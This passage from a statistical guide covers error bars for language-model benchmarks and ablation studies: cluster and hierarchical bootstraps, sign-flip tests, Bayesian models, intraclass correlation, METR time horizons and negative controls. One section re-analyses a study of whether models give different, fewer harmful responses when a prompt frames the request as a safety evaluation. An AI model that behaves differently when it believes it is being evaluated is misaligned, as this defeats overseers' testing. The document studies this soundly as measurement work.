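2. Toss a coin for each question. On tails, reverse the sign of its paired difference.
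3. Recalculate the ratio from step 1 with the new signs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of ratios at least as far from zero as the original one.

If the ablation has no effect, a gain on a question is about as likely as a loss of the same size, so randomly reversing the signs of these changes simulates data with no effect. In a regression with other variables, the analyst first fits the model with the tested effect fixed at zero, then uses one coin toss per cluster to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals.

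This test cannot produce a small p-value from very little data. Six questions have 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns. If all six differences are negative, only two patterns are as extreme, all negative and all positive, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. With five questions the smallest possible p-value is 0.063, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. In the four-question table only one difference is not zero, so every pattern is as extreme as the original and p = 1.

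The method works best for averages and linear regressions. In a logistic regression, which models the odds of a right answer, reversed residuals no longer correspond to right-or-wrong scores. A confidence interval also takes more work than a p-value, because the analyst has to test many possible effect sizes and keep the ones that the test does not reject.

### Five schemes for repeated responses

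Indeed's engineers tested the bootstrap on data with several responses per question. They simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. For each design, they generated 2,000 evaluations and computed every interval from 5,000 resamples. The table gives their results for 200 questions. The first row is for one response per question, and the other rows are for five.

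| Scheme | Coverage | Width of interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap, one response per question | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Single draw: resample questions, then pick one response from each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Majority vote: reduce each question to its most common answer, then resample | 0.0% | 8.9 |

The cluster bootstrap had the narrowest intervals and the right coverage. Its coverage was also good with 100 questions (94.8%) and 400 questions (95.8%). The single-draw scheme fails because its estimate averages 1,000 responses, while its interval reflects the uncertainty of an average of 200.

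The majority-vote intervals never contained the true accuracy of a single response because they estimate the accuracy of the vote. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time on every question. The majority of three responses is then right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time. An interval around 78% is correct only for a product that takes a majority vote. With two responses and ties broken at random, the vote is exactly as accurate as one response, and the coverage was 95.3%.

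The simulated ρ was only about 0.025, because all inputs in the same category were equally difficult, so the simulation is a weak test of the cluster bootstrap's main purpose. With five responses per question and ρ = 0.025, the design effect is 1.1, and pooling all the responses would still give about 94% coverage. At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, and pooling would give about 74%.

The low correlation also makes the hierarchical bootstrap look worse than it would at higher correlations. The variance formulas imply that its interval is 31% too wide at ρ = 0.025, which is what the engineers found. At ρ = 0.5 it would be only 6% too wide, with coverage of about 96%. With hundreds of questions, the two methods should rank the same way at any ρ, but the gap between them will often be small.

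### When the hierarchical bootstrap does better

Anglin obtained the opposite ranking in simulations with few clusters. Each cluster was a person who wrote several texts, and the goal was to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the texts. Anglin created an artificial population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each, in which the classifier's accuracy averaged 90% and ρ was about 0.1. She then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, 1,000 for each sample size.

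With about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95%, and it was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. A standard interval for independent data, which ignores the clusters, contained the true value only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, intervals from a cluster bootstrap that included Anglin's made-up observations contained the true value 91.7% of the time, and those from the hierarchical version did so 94.7% of the time.

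The hierarchical version probably did better because two errors cancelled. Based on the *t* distribution, a percentile interval from 20 clusters should be about 10% wider than it is. Redrawing the texts within each person adds unwarranted variance, which at Anglin's settings also widens the interval by about 10%. With three texts per person, it widens the interval by 22%, which is too much, and Anglin did find the hierarchical version too conservative there. With ten responses per question and ρ = 0.5, it would widen the interval by only 4%, leaving it still too narrow. Correcting for the number of clusters directly is therefore safer.

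Anglin tested such a correction, and it worked with both 3 and 30 texts per person. It starts from the effective sample size, multiplies it by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* is the multiplier for the number of clusters, and puts the result into a formula designed for proportions, such as the Wilson interval. For an effective sample size *n* and an observed accuracy *p̂*, the Wilson interval is

(*np̂* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*np̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4))/(*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

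Suppose 20 questions with ten responses each give an accuracy of 90%, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 200 responses are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, and the correction for having only 20 clusters lowers this to 47. The Wilson interval is then 78% to 96%, whereas pooling the responses as if they were independent would give 86% to 94%. The method's weakness is that ρ is hard to estimate from 20 clusters.

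### A p-value of 0.025 or 0.18

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter with few clusters. The study tested whether models respond differently when the prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation. Its 20 questions were requests to the model, some of them harmful. Each had two wordings and three framings: a safety evaluation, a live user's message or a standalone request.

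In one analysis, Burnat and Davidson compared OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the base model it was trained from. Each model gave seven responses per prompt, for a total of 84 responses per question. They fitted a logistic regression to test whether the extra training had changed the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful responses. With standard errors clustered by question, the p-value was 0.025. They then resampled whole questions 1,000 times, refitted the regression each time and compared the studentized results, which gave p = 0.18.

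Burnat and Davidson kept the regression's p-value of 0.025 as the main result. They argue that some resamples contained almost no harmful responses, which made the standard errors unstable and distorted the test. The estimated effect was still negative in 99.5% of the resamples. They had also chosen the regression in advance, which is a good reason to report its p-value.

The p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends on the same kind of standard error, calculated from the same 20 questions, and on a normal distribution that assumes many clusters. Using a *t* distribution with 19 degrees of freedom raises the p-value to about 0.04. OLMo-3-Instruct gave only 48 harmful responses out of 840, mostly on eight questions, and 29 of them came from a single question, so the evidence for this model comes from far fewer than 20 questions.

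Burnat and Davidson's explanation for the 0.18 is also incomplete. They point to large standard errors in some resamples, with an upper quartile of 0.73 compared with 0.44 in the original data. But the test divides by the standard error, so a large one makes the ratio smaller and lowers the p-value. A high p-value requires resamples in which the estimate moved far from the original and its standard error did not grow in proportion. This can happen in a logistic regression when one group has almost no harmful responses, but the reported figures do not show that it did.

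Two further checks found an effect in the same direction but did not settle whether it was significant. The effect kept its sign in 99.5% of resamples, so the sign rarely depends on which questions are drawn, but this percentile count is too optimistic with 20 clusters. A Bayesian model gave an interval that excluded zero. It allowed each question its own baseline rate of harmful responses but assumed that the framing had the same effect on all of them. It therefore left out differences in the effect between questions, the variation that matters most for a paired comparison. Neither p-value is reliable, and the result is best treated as a tentative finding to test in the 480-question study that Burnat and Davidson plan.

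A simpler comparison in the same study needs no standard error. OLMo-3-Instruct gave fewer harmful responses under the evaluation framing than under the live-user framing on six of 20 questions, and the same number on the other 14. Burnat and Davidson report p = 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size. With only six nonzero differences, an exact two-sided test based on reversing signs cannot give a p-value below 0.031. The exact test leads to nearly the same conclusion without relying on a large-sample approximation.

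### Scores close to 100%

High accuracy causes a separate problem, even with independent data, because the percentile interval has zero width whenever every answer is right. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, this happens 36% of the time. In Anglin's simulations, intervals from both the percentile bootstrap and the textbook formula contained the true accuracy only 66% of the time under these conditions, and about 40% of the time with ten observations. The BCa interval did better but was still unreliable with fewer than 75 observations.

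Adding one made-up success and one made-up failure before resampling brought coverage to 95% or more at every sample size and accuracy that Anglin tested. Adding two of each sometimes reduced coverage to 25% for small samples with a true accuracy of 90% or 95%, because the made-up failures pulled the whole interval too low. For clustered data, Anglin adds one made-up person with one success and one failure.

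The made-up observations are especially useful for F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a classifier's positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of positive texts that it finds). Anglin simulated data in which one text in ten was positive. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage for F1, while the version with one made-up text for each combination of true and predicted label almost always had coverage near 95%. These simulations concern the score of one classifier. A paired difference would need different made-up observations, such as one question that only the intact model gets right and one that only the ablated model gets right.

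### The case for a Bayesian model

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that neither the standard formulas nor the bootstrap is suitable for small benchmarks. The standard formulas depend on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. In each experiment, the researchers drew 100 values for the true accuracy and generated 200 data sets for each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

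For 100 independent questions, the standard formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval was also too narrow. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both worked well. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is before the test, and updates it with the data. The Bayesian interval, called a credible interval, is the middle 95% of the updated distribution.

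For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster its own accuracy, scattered around the overall accuracy θ. A second parameter, *d*, controls the scatter, with ρ = 1/(1 + *d*). They drew *d* from a distribution that makes ρ about 0.6 on average, so these data are much more strongly clustered than Indeed's. Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. A Bayesian model with the same cluster structure had the right coverage at all four sample sizes.

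For the Bayesian calculation, the program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from their prior distributions and weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of right answers in every cluster. It then resamples the values of θ according to these weights and reports the middle 95% of the resampled values. In the timing tests, no method took more than a fifth of a second.

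Bowyer and colleagues' criticism of the bootstrap may not include the cluster bootstrap. The only procedure they describe resamples the original data points. They say they compared "the three primary methods under both the IID and clustered question assumption", where IID means independent draws from one distribution. This could include a cluster version, but they don't describe one, and they write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for clustered data. For a plain average, however, the cluster bootstrap gives almost the same standard error as Miller's formula, so its intervals would presumably have been too narrow as well.

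The simulation also favours the Bayesian model because it draws the true values from the same prior distributions that the analysis assumes, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions for θ and with θ fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and coverage stayed close to ideal. But these checks changed only the overall accuracy. The differences between clusters still followed the pattern that the model assumes, which may not hold for real questions.

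In Anglin's results, the Wilson interval with a corrected sample size also had about the right coverage with as few as five clusters, which weakens the claim that only a Bayesian model works. Anglin's ρ was much lower, though, so the two methods have not been tested under the same conditions. Neither can be used for an ablation experiment without some adaptation. Bowyer and colleagues provide one model for clustered questions and another for paired comparisons of two models, but an ablation with repeated responses needs a single model that handles both clustering and pairing.

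### Hierarchical and mixed models

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide software from the UK AI Security Institute for building Bayesian models with this kind of structure. For an ablation, a suitable model would be

log-odds of a right answer on question *i* = *a* + *u*ᵢ + (*b* + *v*ᵢ) × ablated

The variable "ablated" is 1 for the ablated model and 0 for the intact one. The term *u*ᵢ describes how easy question *i* is, *b* is the typical effect of the ablation, and *v*ᵢ is how much the effect on question *i* differs from *b*. An analyst who leaves out *v*ᵢ assumes that the ablation has the same effect on every question, which was the problem with the Bayesian check in the study of evaluation framing.

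Such models use partial pooling. They pull the estimate for each question or task towards the overall average, and they pull harder when there is little data for it. Luettgau and colleagues say that this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Bowyer and colleagues' simulation supports this for a simpler model. These models take more work, because the analyst has to choose priors and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. With very few clusters, the data provide little information about the spread of *v*ᵢ, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior for that spread.

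Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which have the same structure but do not need priors. On real and simulated benchmarks, these models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals, provided the model was well specified. The added precision requires extra assumptions about the data. Keller and colleagues note that the models provide some ways to check these assumptions, and that the estimated difficulty of each question can help find faulty questions. The cluster bootstrap assumes much less about the distribution of difficulty. With hundreds of questions, an analyst who cares mainly about the average has little reason to accept the extra assumptions.

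### Missing scores

Resampling cannot correct the bias that arises when missing scores differ systematically from the available ones. Suppose half of 1,000 conversations are easy and half are hard, and annotators would rate 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones as good. The true average is 70%. If annotators skip 20% of the easy conversations and 80% of the hard ones, the average of the available ratings is 82%. A cluster bootstrap of those ratings would give an interval centered near 82% instead of 70%.

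A doubly robust estimator combines two models to correct this. One predicts the score *m*ᵢ of each conversation from its known features, and the other predicts the probability πᵢ that it has a rating. The estimate is the average over all conversations of

*m*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/πᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the rating and *r*ᵢ is 1 if there is one and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the predictions with the ratings that exist, and gives more weight to the kinds of conversation that annotators seldom rated. In large samples the estimate is right if either model is right. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, extends the theory to clustered data, such as several questions from one user, and illustrates it with simulations and a data set on conversation quality.

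The method assumes that the known features explain why scores are missing. This assumption is doubtful if an ablation leaves a model unable to write its answer in the required format, because the missing scores are then partly an effect of the ablation. In that case, it is clearer to count these responses as wrong and report their number separately.

### Whether the bootstrap is necessary

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, and the simulations support this. For accuracy with 200 questions and five responses each, Indeed's engineers found that the normal formula applied to question means had 94.7% coverage and the cluster bootstrap had 95.2%, with intervals of almost identical width. The same holds for a paired difference, which is also an average of one number per question.

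Indeed's engineers still prefer the bootstrap because it doesn't need a new derivation for each statistic. For example, they know of a formula for the standard error of Cohen's kappa when each question has one response, but of no clean extension to several responses per question. Ablation studies often use statistics of this kind, such as the share of the original accuracy that an ablation removes, or the ratio of the damage on the target task to the damage on another task.

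The bootstrap is also less accurate for ratio statistics such as kappa and F1. For kappa, with 100 questions and five responses each, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value 93.9% of the time, and the BCa correction raised this to 94.2%. Bowyer and colleagues and Anglin both found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow for F1. It is reasonable to use the bootstrap for a ratio because it is convenient when there are hundreds of questions, but with 20 questions the analyst should compare its result with that of another method.

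### Which method for how many clusters

The table below gives reasonable choices based on these results. Coverage changes gradually with the number of clusters, so the boundaries are approximate.

| Clusters | Accuracy or paired difference | Ratios and other nonlinear statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Result for every cluster; wild cluster bootstrap if there are at least six | Bayesian model, with results for several priors |
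| 10 to 50 | Clustered standard error with the *t* multiplier; wild cluster bootstrap for p-values | Bayesian hierarchical model, compared with a studentized cluster bootstrap |
| 50 to 200 | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap | Cluster bootstrap with BCa |
| More than 200 | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap | Cluster bootstrap |

For a single accuracy near 0 or 100%, the Wilson interval with a corrected sample size is a better choice in the first three rows. If the analyst prefers to resample, adding one made-up cluster helps.

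The number of clusters can also overstate the amount of data. If an ablation changes the answers to only eight of 200 questions, the estimated effect depends on those eight, and its distribution may be far from a bell curve. An analyst should therefore count the questions with a nonzero paired difference before choosing a row.

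## How strongly responses are correlated in real evaluations

The design effect depends on cluster size and the intraclass correlation ρ. An evaluator knows the cluster size in advance but has to measure ρ. Measured values of ρ range from about 0 to 0.89, so clustering hardly changes the error bars in some evaluations and doubles or triples them in others.

### Several questions on one passage

In 2024, Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, first with the naive formula and then with the clustered one.

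| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The last column, which is not from Miller, shows the ρ that would produce each ratio if all clusters in a benchmark were the same size. Passages in reading tests have different numbers of questions, so the true values for DROP and RACE-H are probably somewhat lower.

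The ratios differ because both the cluster size and ρ differ. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H, another reading test, has between three and four. RACE-H's ratio would be about 1.5 if it had 16 questions per passage and kept its low ρ, or if it had DROP's ρ and kept its small clusters. DROP's ratio of 3 requires both large clusters and a high ρ.

MGSM's ρ is only 0.28 even though the ten versions of each problem are translations, probably because a model can solve a problem in one language and fail in another. The versions therefore still provide some separate information.

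Because of the clustering, DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H has roughly a third as many questions, but they are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's technical report on Llama 3 were probably too narrow because Meta ignored clustering.

### Several responses to one question

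Wang measured the other kind of clustering, between responses to the same question. The study, released in December 2025 and since revised, uses question-level results for more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair with enough data, Wang split the variance of the paired difference into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from sampling responses.

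For two models with similar accuracy *p* and one response per question, the variance of the paired difference on a question is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single model's score. Pairing typically halves the variance compared with an unpaired analysis.

Wang explains this with a simple model of question difficulty, in which the questions' true averages follow a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*. Most questions then have averages near 0 or 1. For one language model, half the variance lies between questions and half within them, so ρ = 0.5. If each question is equally hard for both language models, the variance between questions cancels in the difference. Only the variance within questions remains, *p*(1 − *p*)/2 from each model, for a total of *p*(1 − *p*).

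Real models differ somewhat in which questions they get right, so some data noise remains in the paired difference, but at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to the responses. Therefore, ρ for the paired difference was typically below 0.2, although ρ for each model's own scores may be much higher.

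When prediction noise dominates, pairing and averaging work best together. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level:

| Analysis | One response per question | Average of many responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes most of the noise from question difficulty, and averaging removes most of the response noise. Using only one of them leaves noise that still limits the precision.

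The same effect appears in model training. Two versions of a model, A and B, started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model. As training continued, both versions answered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and B scored higher than A throughout. Because the problems were the same every time, B's persistent lead rules out luck in the responses but not luck in the choice of problems.

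Wang used the bootstrap to account for the choice of problems. When Wang resampled the results of models A and B separately, A beat B in many resamples. Resampling them together gave a z-score (the difference between the models divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Averaging each problem's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5.

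The variance formula predicts almost the same improvement. In this experiment, the standard error due to the choice of problems was about a sixth of that due to the responses, so ρ for the paired difference was about 0.027. Five responses per problem should multiply the standard error by √((1 + 4 × 0.027)/5) = 0.47, which would raise the z-score from 1.7 to 3.6.

The z-score of 3.5 is for the average of five checkpoints, not any one version of the model. Wang also did not correct for clustering among questions, although SWE-bench takes its problems from a small number of software projects. If B's advantage was concentrated in one project, the z-score overstates the evidence that B is better in general.

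### What high and low correlations mean

Indeed's engineers estimated ρ for a paired difference on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with questions from 14 subjects. In July 2026 they reported results for five small models on 1,351 mathematics questions and 717 biology questions. Each model answered every question five times with an instruction to reason step by step and five times with an instruction to answer directly. The table shows how many points the reasoning instruction added, with 95% intervals from a paired cluster bootstrap.

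| Model | Gain in mathematics | ρ | Gain in biology | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.3 (39.3 to 45.1) | 0.89 | 4.7 (2.3 to 7.2) | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.6 (5.7 to 9.5) | 0.29 | −17.4 (−19.9 to −14.8) | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 26.7 (23.6 to 29.7) | 0.80 | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | 0.02 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) | 0.07 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.3) | 0.17 |

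A high ρ means that most of the variation comes from stable differences between questions. In mathematics, the reasoning instruction helped Gemma on some questions and not on others, and the pattern was nearly the same each time. Collecting five responses per question instead of one narrowed the interval by only 3%. Treating the five differences per question as independent would have made the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

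A low ρ means that most of the variation comes from chance differences between responses to the same question. For Qwen 3 8B in mathematics, using five responses per question instead of one cut the width of the interval by more than half. With only one, the interval around the one-point loss would probably have included zero. Pooling the responses as if they were independent would have changed the interval little, because the design effect was only about 1.1.

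ρ does not measure the size of the effect. For Qwen 2.5 in biology, the average gain was close to zero but ρ was 0.58. The instruction must have consistently helped on some questions and hurt on others, so that the gains and losses nearly cancelled. An ablation could produce the same pattern, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that it had no effect.

Temperature probably explains why Gemma's values are high even though Wang found that response noise usually dominates paired comparisons. Indeed's engineers set the temperature to 0, so responses varied only with the hardware, how servers batched requests, and which company's servers handled them. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, where response noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

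The Qwen 3 models had low values even at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B scored 91.5% in mathematics when instructed to answer directly, compared with 36.2% for Qwen 2.5, so it probably reasoned under both instructions. If so, the two conditions were almost the same, with little stable difference between them.

One of the largest effects in the table may have little to do with reasoning. Llama 3 lost 17.4 points in biology, but 31% of its step-by-step responses had no answer in the required format, compared with 2% of its direct ones. The engineers counted responses without a correctly formatted answer as wrong. In most of them, the model said it was ready for the question, although the prompt already contained it. The narrow interval around the loss does not identify its cause.

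### When clustering does not change the conclusion

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) compared two ways of resampling the same data. Its benchmark, Lit2Test, contains 200 groups of four related research papers. Four models read each group, and each model proposed an experiment, including the result that would prove its hypothesis wrong. This gave six pairs of proposals per group, or 1,200 in total. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair twice, with the proposals in opposite orders.

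The researchers combined the two judgments of each pair into one result, because treating them as independent would have doubled the apparent sample size. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 950 pairs where both judgments favored the same proposal. This method estimates a strength for each language model, and the difference between two strengths is the log-odds that one language model beats the other.

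The six pairs from one group of papers share the same four proposals, so they are not independent. When the researchers resampled the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 pairs, the intervals became 11% to 27% wider. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples, with GPT-5.2 first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Neighboring models were at least 0.5 apart in strength, while the wider intervals extended only about 0.17 to either side.

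Adjusting for clustering can change the outcome of a significance test only if the result is close enough to the threshold. If the adjustment widens the interval by 27%, a difference loses significance only if it lies between 1.96 and 2.49 naive standard errors from zero. On DROP, where the clustered standard error is 3.05 times the naive one, that range extends to almost 6, so even a result that looks highly significant under the naive test may not be significant after the adjustment.

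The ranking depended less on the resampling unit than on how the other 250 pairs were counted, in which the judge changed its verdict or declared a tie. Counting them all as ties left the order unchanged. Awarding them all to the lower-ranked model would have reversed the order of the top two models and of the bottom two. That assumption is extreme, but bootstrapping the 950 consistent pairs could not have shown that the ranking depended on how the other pairs were counted.

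### Few long tasks in METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress with the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks and fitted a curve of this form:

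probability of success = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so large families do not dominate the result.

Kwa and colleagues computed their error bars using a three-level hierarchical bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. Each resample draws task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) described the same procedure for a larger set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families.

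Families are the right top level for resampling because tasks within a family resemble each other. Resampling tasks and runs as well adds some unnecessary variance, as in any hierarchical bootstrap, but the effect of resampling runs is probably small. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved each task in the last group half the time, ρ across all these tasks is about 0.67. With METR's current six runs per task, resampling the runs would then widen a confidence interval for average success by only about 3%.

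Fitting the curve assumes that runs are independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this assumption "certainly wrong" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but add that the fitted curves can still be right. Their model allows runs on the same task to be correlated and tasks in the same family to share part of their difficulty.

The intervals are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. In a January post on the limitations of the method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a resample leaves out most of the long tasks that the model fails, little data remains to estimate where its success rate drops to half, and the estimated horizon can become very long.

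This problem has grown as models have improved. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The model's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours as of March, so the upper end depends on extending the curve beyond the data, and more runs on the existing tasks would hardly help.

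A few tasks can also change the estimate itself. When METR excluded tasks whose descriptions are public, its estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from five machine learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

METR's intervals do not account for errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for these errors might reduce the horizons of the best models by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Resampling tasks cannot account for these errors because every resample uses the same recorded lengths.

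Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all models together. To use this shared variation when comparing two models, an analyst has to draw the same families and tasks for both. METR's published intervals come from resampling separately for each model, so two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant.

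### What to measure in a pilot run

Because ρ varies so much, a researcher should estimate it in a pilot run before deciding how many responses to collect per question. Indeed's engineers suggest starting with three to five. The pilot should use the same model, temperature and prompts as the main experiment, since ρ can change with any of them.

For an ablation, the quantities to estimate are ω², the variance of the true effect across questions, and the variance of responses within a question for each condition. The variance of the observed question differences is too large an estimate of ω², because it also contains response noise. With *k* responses per condition, the corrected estimate is

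ω² ≈ variance of the observed differences − (*s*²_intact + *s*²_ablated)/*k*

where each *s*² is the within-question variance, calculated by dividing by *k* − 1 and averaged over the questions.

Suppose a pilot has five responses per question in each condition, an observed variance of 0.09 for the paired difference, and a within-question variance of 0.15 in each condition. Response noise accounts for 0.30/5 = 0.06 of the observed variance, so ω² is 0.03 and ρ for the paired difference is 0.03/0.33, or about 0.09. If a new question uses five times as much of the budget as one more response in both conditions, the best number of responses per question is √(5 × 0.30/0.03), or about seven. If we did not subtract the response noise, we would estimate ω² as 0.09, and the same formula would give about four.

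The correction can matter just as much with real data. Wang drew five responses per question from two models on MATH500 and compared the estimates with values based on 1,000 responses. Without the correction, the typical error in the paired variances was as high as 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions could not remove this error because each question's contribution had the same bias.

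The pilot needs a reasonable number of questions. In Wang's tests on simulated and real data, the typical error of the variance estimates was below 25% with 100 questions and below 13% with 400. The variance between questions was the hardest to estimate because it tends to be the smallest. A corrected estimate of ω² can be negative, which usually means the true value is close to zero. In that case, the researcher should try several plausible values of ω² and choose a design that works reasonably well for all of them.

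If questions share passages or templates, the pilot should include several questions from each of several passages or templates, because one question per passage isn't enough to tell whether questions on the same passage are correlated. If they are correlated, part of the budget should go to new passages.

The pilot is also a good time to check for format failures like Llama 3's, because the prompt and the answer extraction are easier to fix before the main run. For a formal test, the number of responses per question should stay fixed after the pilot, because collecting more until the result becomes significant increases the rate of false positives.

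## What a random ablation can rule out: the logic of negative controls

Resampling whole questions gives a sound error bar for the damage an ablation does, but finding out why the damage happened requires a negative control.

Lipsitch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative control. A negative-control outcome replaces the outcome, as in the flu study, which looked at illness before the flu season. A negative-control exposure replaces the suspected cause. Ablation experiments can use both. A random ablation replaces the cause, since the researcher disables randomly chosen components and measures the same task. To replace the outcome, the researcher disables the suspected components and measures an off-target task, which they are not supposed to affect.

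In an ablation experiment, the control has to share the bias from generic damage, which is the loss of accuracy that any comparable disturbance would cause. Disabling one neuron is a poor control for disabling a whole attention layer because, although the neuron probably has nothing to do with the task, removing it does almost no generic damage. Epidemiologists often neglect this condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

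### The inference

The argument from a random ablation has four premises:

1. Ablating the candidate component lowers accuracy on the target task.
2. The drop can come from losing what the candidate contributes to the task, from generic damage, or from both.
3. Ablating the control components does about as much generic damage as ablating the candidate, and removes little that the task depends on.
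4. The candidate's drop is larger than nearly all of the control drops.

Generic damage alone therefore does not explain the drop, so the candidate contributes more to the target task than comparable components do. The comparison does not show whether the candidate also serves other tasks, or what it computes.

The experiment can show that ablating the candidate lowers performance, and that it does so more than the control ablations. The argument also assumes that the candidate and control ablations do equal generic damage, and most of the work in designing a control goes into making that assumption plausible.

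The candidate's effect has to exceed the average drop from random ablations. If ablating the candidate lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, and ablating an average control set lowers it to 70%, generic damage accounts for about ten of the 50 points. Li and Subramani divide the other 40 points by the intact accuracy of 80%, which gives a "necessity" of 0.5. This subtraction assumes that the two kinds of damage add up, which is doubtful when accuracy is close to zero and cannot fall much further.

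### Where the inference can fail

A control ablation may be a milder intervention than the candidate ablation. For example, *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of Gemma 4 31B, reports that disabling one attention head did 2.8 times as much harm as disabling heads with activations of similar size, but only 1.2 times as much as disabling heads whose output projections had a similar norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The output projection determines how strongly a head writes to the residual stream, so most of the head's apparent importance may have come from the strength of its output.

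The random sets may also contain components that the task needs. A random set of five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads includes at least one of the five candidate heads about 16% of the time. When both sets have 50 heads, they share 17 on average. Overlap makes the random ablation more damaging, which shrinks the difference between its effect and the candidate's. It can therefore hide a real effect but rarely creates a false one.

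Studies differ on whether random draws can include the candidates. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) leaves them in the pool, while *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removes them. Removing them weakens the comparison when the sets are large. If the candidates are the 50 heads with the largest effects, the other 94 have smaller effects by construction. The full pool is the right one for testing whether the candidate set is unusual among all sets of its size.

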